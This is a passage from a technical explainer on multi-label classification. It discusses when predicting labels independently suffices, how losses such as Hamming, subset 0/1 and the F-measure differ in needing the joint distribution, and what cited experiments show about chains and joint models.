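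| Both labels 0.4, neither 0.4, each alone 0.1 | 2 | 1.722 | 0.278 | 0 |
| Two switches and a lamp | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |

The total correlation of n labels is at most n − 1 bits. It reaches this maximum when all the labels are present together half the time and absent together the other half.

Total correlation does not measure how often a product produces impossible combinations. In the table, the distribution with a total correlation of 0.278 bits leads to none, while the one with 0.252 bits leads to 11%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, attribute the difference to the direction of the KL divergence. Total correlation averages over combinations that really occur, so impossible ones affect it only by taking probability away from the rest. The reverse divergence averages over combinations drawn from the product, and it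 is infinite if any of them is impossible. The paper describes the resulting text as "individually likely but jointly impossible", and notes that the problem remains even when every separate probability is exact.

Total correlation (TC) does, however, limit how much probability the product can give to combinations that never occur. If that share is m, only 1 − m is left for the other combinations, so the loss exceeds the joint entropy by at least −log(1 − m). With TC in bits, m is therefore at most 1 − 2^(−TC). The ambiguous traffic light reaches this limit, with a total correlation of 1 bit and a share of 0.5.

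The true entropies of real data are unknown, so researchers use trained models to estimate the information lost by assuming independence. Huang and colleagues estimated a loss of 2.50 bits for an English–German translation benchmark and 2.20 for an English–Romanian one. On these benchmarks, word-by-word models scored 15.3 and 10.0 points higher than independent ones in BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations. On a synthetic dataset with an estimated loss of 0.92 bits, the difference was only 0.35 points. The loss can be much smaller in ordinary multi-label data. In *Coarse composition suffices* (2026), a joint model of four peptide activities improved on the product of separate predictions by 0.02 nats per peptide.

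### Whether a more powerful encoder removes the limit

A more powerful encoder does not remove this limit. The per-label probabilities can vary with x in any way, but the encoder only chooses these n probabilities, and the output layer still multiplies them. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) considers an ideal model that can compute any function from inputs to n probabilities. Even this model cannot represent "red only or green only, with equal probability", because the support theorem applies to each input separately.

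The objection is right about inputs that determine their labels, because the joint entropy, every label's entropy and the total correlation are then all zero. Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, tested such a case. They represented each lamp by a picture of a handwritten digit, a one for on and a zero for off, and gave each picture to its own network. After training, the factorised output gave high probability to the correct combination in all four cases. This is consistent with the theorem, since a clear digit determines whether its lamp is on.

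The product can be correct even when the labels are uncertain. If the two digits were smudged separately, each lamp would be uncertain, but learning one would reveal nothing about the other. The product fails when the remaining uncertainty links the labels. Van Krieken and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car with part of its view blocked. If an obstacle hid the traffic light in one photograph out of ten, with red and green equally likely, and the other nine were clear, using the product would add an average of 0.1 bits of loss per photograph.

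A model can also be uncertain about a clear input. In another of their examples, the training pairs of handwritten zeros and ones are labelled only by whether the two digits differ. A model that reads every zero as a one and every one as a zero fits these labels as well as a correct model does. Given two different digits, a model that represented this ambiguity would assign 0.5 to "zero, one" and 0.5 to "one, zero". A factorised output with the same per-digit probabilities assigns 0.25 to each of the four possible pairs, so it gives a probability of only 0.5 to the digits being different, which is the one fact the data establish.

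Another objection, from Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires, is that programs that compute labels from independent random choices can represent any distribution if the programming language is general enough. For the traffic light, a program can flip one fair coin and output red only for heads and green only for tails. The labels are then perfectly dependent, although the coin flip is the program's only random choice. Van Krieken and colleagues accept this in their 2025 paper but reply that the coin is a hidden variable, which turns the model into a mixture of factorised distributions. A standard multi-label network has no such variable, and its independent choices are the labels themselves.

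## Which measures of success need the joint distribution

A factorised output can give a label combination the wrong probability and still lead to the best possible prediction. The main theoretical defence of separate prediction builds on this, assuming that the loss is a sum over labels, with each label's error counted separately, and that the per-label probabilities are correct. The best decision about each label then depends only on that label's probability, so the joint distribution cannot improve the predictions.

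Suppose that exactly one of three labels, A, B and C, is present in an input, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A classifier that knows this distribution still has to choose a set of labels, and the best choice depends on the measure. Hamming loss is the fraction of labels predicted wrongly. Subset 0/1 loss is 1 unless the whole combination is right. The F-measure, for which higher is better, compares the true combination y with the prediction ŷ as follows:

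F(y, ŷ) = 2 Σ_i y_i ŷ_i / (Σ_i y_i + Σ_i ŷ_i)

The Jaccard distance is 1 minus the ratio of the number of labels in both sets to the number in at least one of them. If both sets are empty, the F-measure is 1 and the Jaccard distance is 0. The table gives the expected values for four predictions.

| Prediction | Hamming loss | Subset 0/1 loss | F-measure | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.333 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
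| A | 0.400 | 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| A and B | 0.533 | 1 | 0.467 | 0.650 |
| A, B and C | 0.667 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 |

The best prediction is no labels under Hamming loss, A alone under subset 0/1 loss and Jaccard distance, and all three labels under the F-measure. The true label set is never empty and never contains all three labels.

### Losses that add up over labels

For Hamming loss the proof is short. As with binary cross-entropy, the expected loss of a prediction ŷ is a sum with one term for each label:

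(1/n) Σ_i P(y_i ≠ ŷ_i | x)

The term for label i is 1 − q_i if the classifier predicts the label and q_i if it does not, where q_i is again the true per-label probability. Predicting the label is better exactly when q_i exceeds 0.5. The classifier can set each ŷ_i separately, so minimising every term minimises the sum. In the example, all three probabilities are below 0.5. Predicting no labels gives a loss of (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.333, and adding A replaces the 0.4 with 0.6, which raises the loss to 0.4.

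The proof works for any loss that is a sum of separate penalties for each label, even if the penalties are unequal. If missing a label is four times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier should predict label i when 4q_i exceeds 1 − q_i, which means when q_i is above 0.2. It would then predict all three labels in the example. Changing the relative penalties moves the threshold, but the classifier still does not need the joint distribution.

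Dembczyński and colleagues extend the argument to measures computed for each label over a whole test set and then averaged over the labels. These include the macro-averaged F-measure, even though the F-measure of a single label is not a sum over examples. A classifier therefore needs the joint distribution for the per-example F-measure in the table, but not for the macro-averaged one.

### Putting labels in order

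Some applications need a ranking of the labels instead of a set. Rank loss counts the pairs in which an absent label is ranked ahead of a present one, and counts a tie as half an error. Dembczyński and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 of their 2012 paper that sorting the labels by their per-label probabilities minimises the expected rank loss whatever the joint distribution, even though the loss compares labels with each other.

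The proof looks at one pair at a time. Putting label i ahead of label j is a mistake when j is present and i is absent, and the reverse order is a mistake when i is present and j is absent. The first order is better if

P(y_i = 1, y_j = 0 | x) > P(y_i = 0, y_j = 1 | x)

Adding to each side the probability that both labels are present turns this into q_i > q_j, so the dependence between the two labels cancels. Sorting by q_i satisfies this condition for every pair, so no other order can do better.

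The theorem does not apply to a normalised version of rank loss, which divides the number of misordered pairs by the number that could be misordered. That second number is r(n − r) when r of the n labels are present, so the weight of a mistake depends on how many other labels the input has. Suppose that an input with four possible labels has A alone with probability 0.45, B and C together with probability 0.55, and never D. Ordinary rank loss is lowest when B and C are ranked first. The normalised loss is lowest when A is ranked first, because an input with one label has only three pairs that could be misordered and an input with two labels has four. This gives A a weight of 0.45/3 = 0.150 and B and C a weight of 0.55/4 = 0.138 each.

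This still does not require a model of the joint distribution. *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Loss Minimization* (Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Hüllermeier, 2012) shows that a learner can handle each label separately if it multiplies each training example's loss by its weight, 1/(r(n − r)). With weighted cross-entropy, the outputs for the input above would approach 0.52 for A and 0.48 for B and C, which gives the right order. The paper also bounds the excess rank loss by a multiple of the square root of the excess training loss, so the ranking approaches the best possible one as the training loss approaches its minimum. Gao and Zhou had shown in 2011 that the most common losses that compare labels in pairs lack this guarantee, although such losses seem better suited to ranking.

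*Multi-Label Learning with Stronger Consistency Guarantees* (2024) describes the binary relevance loss as consistent only for Hamming loss, meaning that minimising it leads to the best predictions for no other measure. This is correct for subset 0/1 loss and the per-example F-measure, but binary relevance with the logistic loss is also consistent for ordinary rank loss.

### Getting the whole combination right

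The expected subset 0/1 loss of a prediction is 1 minus the probability of that exact label combination, so the best prediction is the most probable combination, called the joint mode. In the example, the joint mode is A alone, with an expected loss of 0.6. The thresholded prediction contains no labels and has an expected loss of 1, because one label is always present.

Dembczyński and colleagues give two conditions, either of which guarantees that Hamming loss and subset 0/1 loss have the same best prediction:

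- The labels are conditionally independent given x. The probability of a combination is then a product with one factor per label, and the largest product consists of the largest factors.
- The joint mode has a probability of at least 0.5. Each label then takes the value it has in that combination at least half the time, so thresholding leads to the same answer.

The second condition covers many practical cases. It holds for any input that nearly determines its labels, however strongly the labels depend on each other. In the earlier example of two labels whose errors were identical, the combination with both labels present had a probability of 0.9, so a classifier could ignore the dependence and still get the best subset 0/1 loss. The example with A, B and C meets neither condition, because the labels exclude each other and the most probable combination has a probability of only 0.4.

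If the two answers differ, choosing the wrong one can greatly increase the expected loss. The regret of a prediction is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any prediction achieves. Proposition 4 of the 2012 paper shows that the subset 0/1 regret of the best Hamming prediction is always less than 0.5. The answers can differ only if the joint mode has a probability below 0.5. Even the best prediction then has an expected loss above 0.5, and no loss exceeds 1. The limit cannot be lowered. Suppose A alone has probability 0.49, the pair B and C has 0.49, and the empty set has 0.02. Each label then has a probability of 0.49, so thresholding predicts the empty set. Its expected loss is 0.98, against 0.51 for either of the likely combinations, so the regret is 0.47. In the running example, the regret is 0.4.

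The opposite mistake can cost even more. Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues (2022), in *A flexible class of dependence-aware multi-label loss functions*, give a case in which the two answers have no label value in common. Three labels are all absent with probability 0.25, while all three together and each of the three pairs have a probability of 0.1875. Nothing is the joint mode, but each label is present with probability 0.5625, so the best Hamming prediction is all three. Proposition 5 of the 2012 paper gives the general limit. With n labels, for n greater than 3, the Hamming regret of the joint mode is always less than

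(n − 2) / (n + 2)

and it can come arbitrarily close. For ten labels the limit is 0.667. A distribution near it makes "nothing" very slightly more probable than each of eleven other combinations, namely all ten labels and every set of nine. Predicting the joint mode gets about 83% of the labels wrong, whereas predicting all ten gets about 17% wrong.

These are worst cases, and practitioners often see something milder. In *Multi-label classification*, Wu and Zhu (2020) seek to explain why, with few labels, methods that optimise Hamming loss often do at least as well on subset accuracy (1 minus subset 0/1 loss) as methods that optimise it directly. Their explanation uses bounds on the error after training on limited data. The bound on subset 0/1 loss grows at most in proportion to the number of labels for a method that optimises Hamming loss, and with the square root of that number for a method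 that optimises subset accuracy. The difference is small for six labels and large for a thousand. These bounds only limit how large the error can be, so they make the observation plausible but don't prove that it must occur.

### F-measure and Jaccard distance

The per-example F-measure needs more than the per-label probabilities but much less than the full joint distribution. In the original example, the per-label probabilities were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and predicting all three labels was best. The per-label probabilities are the same if all three labels occur together with probability 0.3, A occurs alone with probability 0.1, and no label occurs with probability 0.6. But predicting nothing then has an expected F-measure of 0.6, while predicting all three has 0.35. A method that multiplies the per-label probabilities cannot distinguish the two cases and would predict all three labels in both.

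Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013), in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers*, describe an exact method that needs only n² + 1 numbers for each input. For twenty labels that is 401, compared with 1,048,575 for the joint distribution. The method first fixes the size k of the predicted set. The F-measure's denominator is then k plus the number of labels present, s, so the expected F-measure is a sum with one term for each predicted label:

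2 Σ_s P(y_i = 1 and s labels are present | x) / (s + k)

For each k, the best set consists of the k labels with the largest terms. The method compares the best sets of every size from 1 to n with the empty set, whose expected F-measure is the probability that no label is present. The calculation needs that probability and one probability for every pair of label i and count s. In the running example, s is always 1, so the best sets of one, two and three labels score 2 × 0.4/2 = 0.4, 2 × 0.7/3 = 0.467 and 2 × 1/4 = 0.5.

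A learner can estimate these numbers one label at a time. In *Optimizing the F-Measure in Multi-Label Classification*, Dembczyński, Jachnik and colleagues (2013) train a separate multi-class model for each label. The model's target is 0 if the label is absent and otherwise the number of labels present in the input. They prove that the resulting predictions approach the best possible F-measure as the estimates become accurate. With limited data, the models may contradict each other, for example by giving different probabilities that all n labels are present, because they are trained separately. The extra numbers also don't always help much. On five of six benchmark datasets, a version that assumed independence came within one percentage point of the exact method or beat it.

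Thresholding at 0.5 gives an F-measure of 0 in the running example, where 0.5 was possible. Waegeman and colleagues state in their Theorem 3.1 that this shortfall of 0.5 is the worst possible, but it can be larger. If exactly two of five labels are present and all ten pairs are equally likely, each label has a probability of 0.4, so thresholding again predicts nothing and scores 0. Predicting all five labels scores 4/7, or about 0.57.

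For a single prediction, the ratio inside Jaccard distance equals F/(2 − F), where F is the F-measure, so the two measures always rank predictions the same way when the label combination is known. The rankings can differ when the measures are averaged over several possible combinations. In the table, predicting all three labels scores best on the F-measure, while predicting A scores best on Jaccard distance. The 2012 paper by Dembczyński and colleagues describes it as an open question whether the best prediction for either measure has a closed formula. The paper also reports a common belief that Jaccard distance is much harder to optimise exactly, and it gives no counterpart to the n² + 1 numbers for that measure.

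### Experiments with known distributions

Researchers can measure how close a method comes to the best achievable loss only on data they have generated themselves. *Regret Analysis for Performance Metrics in Multi-Label Classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, 2010) did this with three labels and 1,000 training examples, repeated 30 times. It compared binary relevance with a label powerset classifier, which treats every label combination as a class and predicts the most probable one. In one dataset the labels were conditionally independent. In the other, each label's probability depended on the labels before it, and the third label almost never appeared without the first.

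| Method | Hamming loss, independent | Subset 0/1 loss, independent | Hamming loss, dependent | Subset 0/1 loss, dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary relevance | 0.421 | 0.809 | 0.390 | 0.737 |
| Label powerset | 0.421 | 0.810 | 0.423 | 0.610 |
| Best possible | 0.416 | 0.802 | 0.390 | 0.603 |

On the independent data, the two methods performed equally well. On the dependent data, each came close to the best possible value for one loss and clearly missed it for the other. A third method estimated the probability of every label combination and used those estimates to compute the best answer for each loss. It reached 0.396 and 0.614 on the dependent data, so its estimate of the joint distribution worked for both losses, but for Hamming loss it was no better than binary relevance.

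The 2012 paper varied the kind of dependence more systematically. Its labels had straight-line boundaries in a two-dimensional input space, and random errors then flipped some of the labels. The researchers trained each method on only 50 examples, tested it on 10,000, and repeated every experiment 100 times. For ten labels, the three most informative settings have the same lowest Hamming loss but very different lowest subset 0/1 losses.

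| Errors | Lowest Hamming loss | Lowest subset 0/1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each label flips independently with probability 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| All labels flip together with probability 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Exactly one label flips, chosen at random | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Stacking trains a second classifier for each label, which corrects the initial prediction using the predictions for the other labels. When errors were independent, stacking beat binary relevance on Hamming loss, with the largest gain when all labels had the same decision boundary. Because the labels were conditionally independent, the gain must have come from better per-label estimates.

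When all labels flipped together, conditional dependence was as strong as possible, yet the label powerset classifier did worse than binary relevance on both losses, and stacking did best. The correct combination had a probability of 0.9, so the same prediction was best for both losses and modeling the labels jointly offered no advantage.

The methods performed differently only in the last setting, where exactly one of the ten labels flips. The error-free combination never occurs there, but predicting it minimizes Hamming loss because each of its labels is correct 90% of the time. Its subset 0/1 loss is 1. Predicting one of the ten combinations that do occur lowers the subset 0/1 loss to 0.9 but raises the Hamming loss from 0.1 to 0.18. Binary relevance and stacking did best on Hamming loss, and label powerset did best on subset 0/1 loss, as the theory predicts. The running example has the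 same structure, since exactly one label differs from "nothing".

### Whether the loss matches the need

The defence of separate prediction assumes a loss that adds up over labels, but such a loss does not always measure what a user cares about. If A, B and C are possible faults in a machine and a mechanic will replace one part, the useful answer is A. If the mechanic will inspect every part on the list, missing the fault is worse than an extra inspection, and a sum over labels that penalises misses more than false alarms describes the goal well. For an archive in which people search for one tag at a time, plain Hamming loss may be adequate.

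Hüllermeier and colleagues criticise both standard losses as extreme. Hamming loss is often close to zero because most labels are absent from most inputs. In the hospital records with 8,921 labels and at most 80 per record, a classifier that predicts no labels has a Hamming loss below 0.9%. Subset 0/1 loss is usually high when there are many labels, and it penalises a prediction with one wrong label as much as one with every label wrong.

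They propose families of losses that lie in between. For a prediction that gets c of n labels right, the polynomial loss is

1 − (c/n)^α

With α = 1 this is Hamming loss, and as α grows it approaches subset 0/1 loss. The binomial loss has a whole number k as its parameter and gives the fraction of all groups of k labels in which at least one label is wrong:

1 − C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels out of n. Setting k = 1 gives Hamming loss and k = n gives subset 0/1 loss. The expected binomial loss depends only on the joint distributions of groups of k labels, so for k = 2 the joint probabilities of pairs are enough to compute it.

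In the running example, a small change from Hamming loss changes the best prediction from no labels to A. With k = 2, predicting no labels always gets two labels right, and so one pair out of three, for a loss of 0.667. Predicting A gets all three pairs right with probability 0.4 and none otherwise, for a loss of 0.6. With the polynomial loss, predicting A becomes better than predicting no labels when α exceeds about 1.8.

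Hüllermeier and colleagues intend these losses mainly as a tool for analysing classifiers. They imagine three labels that are always all present or all absent. One learner predicts each label separately, with an accuracy of 0.8 and independent errors. Another predicts either all the labels or none, and is right half the time. Their subset 0/1 losses are nearly equal, at 0.488 and 0.5, although only the second learner has captured the dependence. For subsets of k = 1, 2 and 3 labels, the first learner's loss rises from 0.2 to 0.36 to 0.488, while the second's stays at 0.5. (The paper gives 0.32 for the middle value, but the chance of getting a pair right is 0.8², or 0.64.) A low subset 0/1 loss therefore does not prove that a classifier models dependence, because accurate separate predictions can also produce one.

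### How accurate the probabilities must be

The other premise is less demanding for some losses than for others. Hamming loss requires only that each estimate fall on the correct side of 0.5. If the true probability is 0.6, an estimate of 0.9 does not increase the loss. An estimate on the wrong side raises the expected loss by |2q_i − 1|/n, which is small when q_i is near 0.5. For example, estimating A's probability as 0.6 when it is 0.4 adds 0.2/3, or about 0.067. Rank loss requires only that the estimates put the labels in the correct order. The F-measure depends on the sizes of the probabilities, because they determine how many labels to predict.

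No joint model can achieve a lower expected Hamming loss than thresholding the true per-label probabilities at 0.5. So if a joint model achieves a lower Hamming loss than separate classifiers on a large test set, the separate classifiers must have put some probabilities on the wrong side of 0.5. Dembczyński and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2010 paper with two noise-free labels. The second label is an exclusive-or of two conditions on the input, which a linear classifier cannot represent, as in the earlier XOR example.

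| Method | Hamming loss | Subset 0/1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Binary relevance, linear classifiers | 0.240 | 0.475 |
| Label powerset, linear classifiers | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Binary relevance, rule-based classifiers | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Here too, the apparent benefit of modelling dependence comes from a more flexible classifier. Label powerset combines several linear classifiers, one for each pair of classes, and can therefore form boundaries that a single linear classifier cannot. Binary relevance outperforms label powerset when it uses a more flexible classifier.

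Accuracy can also matter more than the choice of loss. Hüllermeier and colleagues consider five labels and a user who wants the whole combination to be right. If separate classifiers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. A joint classifier has to choose among 32 combinations, which is harder to learn. If it is right only 40% of the time, the separate classifiers do better, even though theory recommends the joint one for this task. If the separate classifiers are each right only 80% of the time, all five are right 33% of the time, and the joint classifier does better. The researchers found a similar effect with a nearest-neighbour method that chose the label combination with the lowest loss on nine similar training examples. On two of five datasets, choosing by subset 0/1 loss gave a worse subset 0/1 loss on new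 data than any other setting they tried.

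## Why labels are predicted separately, and how much modelling dependence gains

Separate prediction has practical advantages that don't depend on the loss. Each label needs one weight vector and one offset, so the output layer grows in proportion to the number of labels. For the hospital records with 8,921 labels, and an encoder with 768 features (a common size for language models), the output layer has 6.9 million parameters. The same labels form 39.8 million pairs, so adding even one parameter per pair would make it several times larger. Once the encoder has run, the network can also compute every score at the same time. Models that predict labels one after another can't do this, as Zhang, Ping and colleagues (2026) point out in *HyperLabel*, and they also pass errors from early labels on to later ones.

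With a large vocabulary, most label combinations never occur in training. Corel5k, a widely used image collection, has 374 labels and 5,000 images, so it contains at most 5,000 of about 10^112 possible combinations. A label powerset classifier gives zero probability to any combination missing from its training data. Separate classifiers can predict a new combination if each of its labels has enough training examples.

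Missing annotations are also easy to handle, because training can drop the loss term for a blank label. A joint model has to sum the probabilities of every way of filling the blanks, which is 2^m combinations for m blanks unless its structure allows a shortcut. Dropping the term is safe only if, for a given input, the chance of a blank doesn't depend on the true value. Databases of antimicrobial peptides (short protein fragments that kill microbes) break this condition, because they record experimentally confirmed activities and leave untested ones blank. A classifier that ignored all the blanks would be trained on only positive examples.

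When labels are predicted separately, a developer can add a label by keeping the encoder fixed and fitting one new weight vector, which leaves all other predictions unchanged. Removing a label from the middle of a classifier chain means retraining every later classifier that used it. Read and Hollmén, in *Multi-label Classification using Labels as Hidden Nodes*, list this inflexibility among the drawbacks of structured models, and add that the number of variants to choose from can tempt practitioners to use separate classifiers instead. With separate classifiers, a developer can also set a different threshold for each label, such as a low one for a dangerous disease, and change it without retraining.

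Software also makes it easy to predict labels separately. Scikit-learn, for example, has a ready-made wrapper that fits one classifier per target. *Multi-Label Clinical Text Eligibility Classification and Summarization System* (2025) applied the wrapper to clinical text and found that it performed comparably to a classifier chain.

### Comparisons with the same features

An experiment that measures the gain from modelling dependence should change only how the labels are treated. *Coarse composition suffices* comes close to this. It predicts whether a peptide acts against bacteria, fungi, viruses or parasites, with a fifth label, "antimicrobial", that is present whenever any of the four is. All methods used the same 330 features and the same base model, TabPFN, a pretrained network that takes a table of labelled examples together with the new cases and returns probabilities without further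 training. There were 65,870 labelled examples and 16,489 test peptides. Average precision measures how well a method ranks the peptides that have a label above those that lack it, and a perfect score is 100.

| Method | Passes through the model | Prediction time (seconds) | Mean average precision, five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 5 | 646 | 77.01 |
| Label powerset | 1 | 128 | 77.79 |
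| Chain, all 32 combinations | 32 | 4,116 | 77.76 |
| Chain, one path | 5 | 907 | 75.27 |
| Average of eight chains | 40 | 3,791 | 76.89 |

The best joint method gained 0.78 points over separate classifiers. It was also the fastest, because TabPFN must process the examples again for each classifier. Separate prediction therefore does not always take the least compute when there are few labels and no shared encoder.

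The joint distribution did improve on the four activities, where the chain that evaluates all combinations had a mean log-likelihood of −0.28266 per test peptide, compared with −0.30271 for the product of separate predictions. This means the chain gave the true combination about 2% more probability on (geometric) average. The paper takes this as direct evidence of dependence that a model can exploit. But the product's loss includes errors in its per-label probabilities as well as the total correlation, so the difference would measure dependence alone only if both models estimated equally well.

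Modelling dependence could gain little when ranking peptides by a single activity. The researchers gave a classifier the true values of the other three activities, which no real method would have, and its mean average precision over the four activities rose from 71.74 to 76.73. The label powerset achieved 19.5% of that increase and the full chain 18.9%, or about one point each. The possible gain was largest where examples were scarce. It was 9.66 points for activity against parasites, which only 77 test peptides have, compared with 0.82 points for activity against bacteria.

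Other choices affected the scores more than modelling dependence did. Halving the number of labelled examples lowered the separate classifiers' score by 5.01 points, more than six times the gap between them and the label powerset. The single-path chain did badly because it passed probabilities to classifiers whose training examples contained only zeros and ones. Rounding those probabilities raised its score on the four activities from 69.70, below the separate classifiers, to 72.43, above them.

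Tian and colleagues also compared two versions of a regression tree model, with and without correlations between the labels. In simulations with three labels, they measured the KL divergence between the true distribution and each version's estimate.

| Strength of the input signal | Joint model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.058 | 0.485 |
| Strong | 0.101 | 0.408 |

The joint model was much closer to the truth in both settings, but its subset accuracy was better only when the signal was weak. When the signal is strong, the input largely determines each label, so a better estimate of the remaining dependence rarely changes which combination of labels is predicted.

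The difference was small on real data. In a dataset of 555 patients with coronary heart disease and five possible syndromes, the joint model predicted 19% of the syndrome combinations correctly and the separate models 18%, averaged over ten random splits. Always predicting the most common combination was correct 14% of the time. Tian and colleagues call the one-point difference statistically significant. On a second measure, which they call accuracy, both models scored 0.56.

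They also report, without giving figures, that separate models generally had the lower Hamming loss. The joint model may still have estimated single labels just as well, because by default it predicts the most probable combination, which suits subset 0/1 loss. Thresholding its per-label probabilities would suit Hamming loss. Comparing models on both losses with a single prediction therefore mixes the quality of the model with the choice of decision rule.

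The two rules often agree. For one patient, the joint model gave the five syndromes probabilities of 0.669, 0.152, 0.521, 0.602 and 0.823, so thresholding assigns all but the second. That is also the most probable combination, with a joint probability of only 0.222. Treating the labels as independent gives the combination a probability of 0.146. This is a poor estimate of the chance that the whole diagnosis is right, but it leads to the same diagnosis.

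### Label attention on top of a pretrained encoder

Pretrained encoders supply much better features than the older benchmarks had, which leaves less room for modelling label dependence to improve predictions. Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026), in *Error Understanding in Program Code*, tested this on 82,774 faulty Python programs written by students. Each program had, on average, 2.63 of 11 error types. Both versions of the classifier used CodeT5+, a language model pretrained on code, as the encoder. One used the standard linear output layer, and the other added label attention, which lets vectors for the labels influence each other before the network computes the scores. The table gives averages over five training runs. One-error is the share of programs whose top-ranked label is wrong, weighted F1 averages the labels' F1 scores in proportion to their frequency, and macro-F1 counts all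 labels equally.

| Measure | Linear layer | Label attention | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-error (lower is better) | 0.0708 | 0.0680 | 0.011 |
| Hamming loss (lower is better) | 0.0815 | 0.0857 | 0.064 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.8251 | 0.8214 | 0.066 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.7600 | 0.7353 | 0.016 |
| Whole combination correct | 0.5370 | 0.5158 | 0.061 |

Label attention ranked a correct label first slightly more often, but improved none of the measures that depend on thresholds. Amin and colleagues describe macro-F1 as level, yet their figures show a statistically significant fall of 2.5 points. They suggest that label attention had little dependence to exploit because only a few pairs of frequent errors often occur together. However, they counted co-occurrences, which measures marginal dependence, not how much dependence remains once the program is known.

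A more basic reason to expect little gain from label attention is that its output is still factorised, so it can't represent dependence between labels given the input. It computes all the label vectors from the same shared features, and the network still ends in one sigmoid per label, trained with binary cross-entropy. The experiment therefore compares two ways of computing per-label probabilities, label attention and a linear layer. Label attention was also less stable, since the share of fully correct label combinations had a standard deviation of 0.0164 across runs, against 0.0027 for the linear layer.

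The encoder mattered far more than the output layer. With the linear layer, replacing RoBERTa, a general language model, with CodeT5+ raised the share of fully correct combinations from 41.5% to 53.7%.

### Chains as hidden layers

Comparisons across many datasets have generally favoured chains. *Classifier Chains* (2019), a review of the method, counts at least a hundred empirical evaluations that include chains and describes the method as often among the most competitive. Touw and van de Velden cite studies by Moyano and colleagues (2018) and Bogatinovski and colleagues (2022), in which ensembles of chains ranked near the top on various measures. They also cite work in which separate classifiers performed about as well.

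Read and Hollmén offer an explanation for the gain from chains that doesn't involve dependence between labels. In a chain, the prediction for one label is an input to the next classifier, so it acts like a hidden unit in a neural network. A chain of linear classifiers can therefore draw nonlinear boundaries that a single linear classifier can't, as in the XOR example. If this is the source of the gain, a more flexible base classifier should produce much of it without linking the labels.

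The comparison covers nine methods on ten standard datasets of text, images, audio, video and biological data, with 6 to 374 labels each. Results are averages over ten random splits. The middle column below gives the unweighted mean over the ten datasets. The average ranks, where 1 is best, also include a small artificial dataset.

| Method | Mean share of combinations fully correct | Average rank on that measure | Average rank on Hamming loss |
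|---|---|---|---|
| Separate logistic regressions | 0.22 | 6.95 | 5.82 |
| Chain of logistic regressions | 0.24 | 4.55 | 6.27 |
| Separate random forests | 0.25 | 5.09 | 1.32 |
| Chain with synthetic labels and an extra layer | 0.28 | 2.55 | 3.50 |

A random forest combines many decision trees and can represent curved boundaries by itself. Separate random forests ranked best by far on Hamming loss. On the same measure, the ordinary chain did slightly worse than separate logistic regressions. This agrees with the theory that minimizing Hamming loss requires only good per-label probabilities.

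The result is less clear for whole combinations of labels. The random forests have a higher mean only because of one dataset of medical texts, where they got 68% of combinations right and the chain got 46%. Over the other nine datasets, the chain averaged 22% and the random forests 20%. On a dataset of yeast genes, the chain got 18% right and the random forests 10%. A better base classifier therefore accounts for much of the apparent gain from chains, but on some datasets joint prediction still does better when the whole combination has to be right.

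The synthetic labels in the last row test the hidden-layer explanation more directly. They come at the start of the chain, and each is a random yes-or-no function of the input and possibly of the synthetic labels before it. They add features but no information about how the real labels are related. Read and Hollmén generated 150 datasets, each with ten labels and 10,000 examples. The real labels were fixed functions of the input, so they were conditionally independent. The table gives the share of label combinations that each method got fully correct.

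| Method | Curved boundaries | Straight boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate logistic regressions | 0.558 | 0.913 |
| Chain | 0.573 | 0.909 |
| Chain with synthetic labels | 0.647 | 0.893 |

With curved boundaries, linking the real labels gained only 1.5 points over separate classifiers, and the random features added another 7.4. With straight boundaries, where a linear classifier is already adequate, both additions caused overfitting and made the predictions worse. In another test, which added the six labels of an image dataset one at a time, chaining clearly helped logistic regression but made little difference to random forests.

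A joint method may beat separate classifiers because it has more capacity, not because it models dependence. To rule this out, experimenters have to give the separate classifiers equally good features. Ensembles of chains may also win without any benefit from modelling dependence, because averaging many models usually improves predictions whether or not the labels depend on each other. In the peptide study, the average of eight chains performed slightly worse than the separate classifiers, although each chain used a smaller internal TabPFN ensemble.

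### Weak baselines

Researchers often use separate classifiers as a baseline for a new method, but few tune them carefully. In *Optimal performance of Binary Relevance CNN in targeted multi-label text classification*, Yang and Emmert-Streib (2024) trained a separate convolutional network for each label, tuned its settings, and compared these networks with models that add label information to BERT, a pretrained language model. The table gives micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all labels, followed by macro-F1.

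| Dataset | Labels | Separate linear classifiers | Separate tuned networks | Best BERT-based label model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-science abstracts | 54 | 0.646 / 0.529 | 0.750 / 0.645 | 0.749 / 0.612 |
| Reuters-21578 news | 90 | 0.851 / 0.402 | 0.891 / 0.558 | 0.908 / 0.675 |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 10 | 0.458 / 0.452 | 0.725 / 0.728 | 0.635 / 0.645 |
| RCV1-v2 news | 101 | 0.852 / 0.662 | 0.872 / 0.692 | 0.885 / 0.731 |

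The label models do much better than the linear classifiers on every dataset. On the abstracts, for example, their micro-F1 is 10.3 points higher. They have no such advantage over the tuned networks, with each approach doing better on two datasets.

The models being compared also differ in their encoders and training, so the result doesn't show that dependence is useless. For the abstracts in the AAPD dataset, Yang and Emmert-Streib trained two configurations and kept the better one for each label. They describe noticing the benefit "during AAPD testing", so the test results may have guided the choice and inflated the score.

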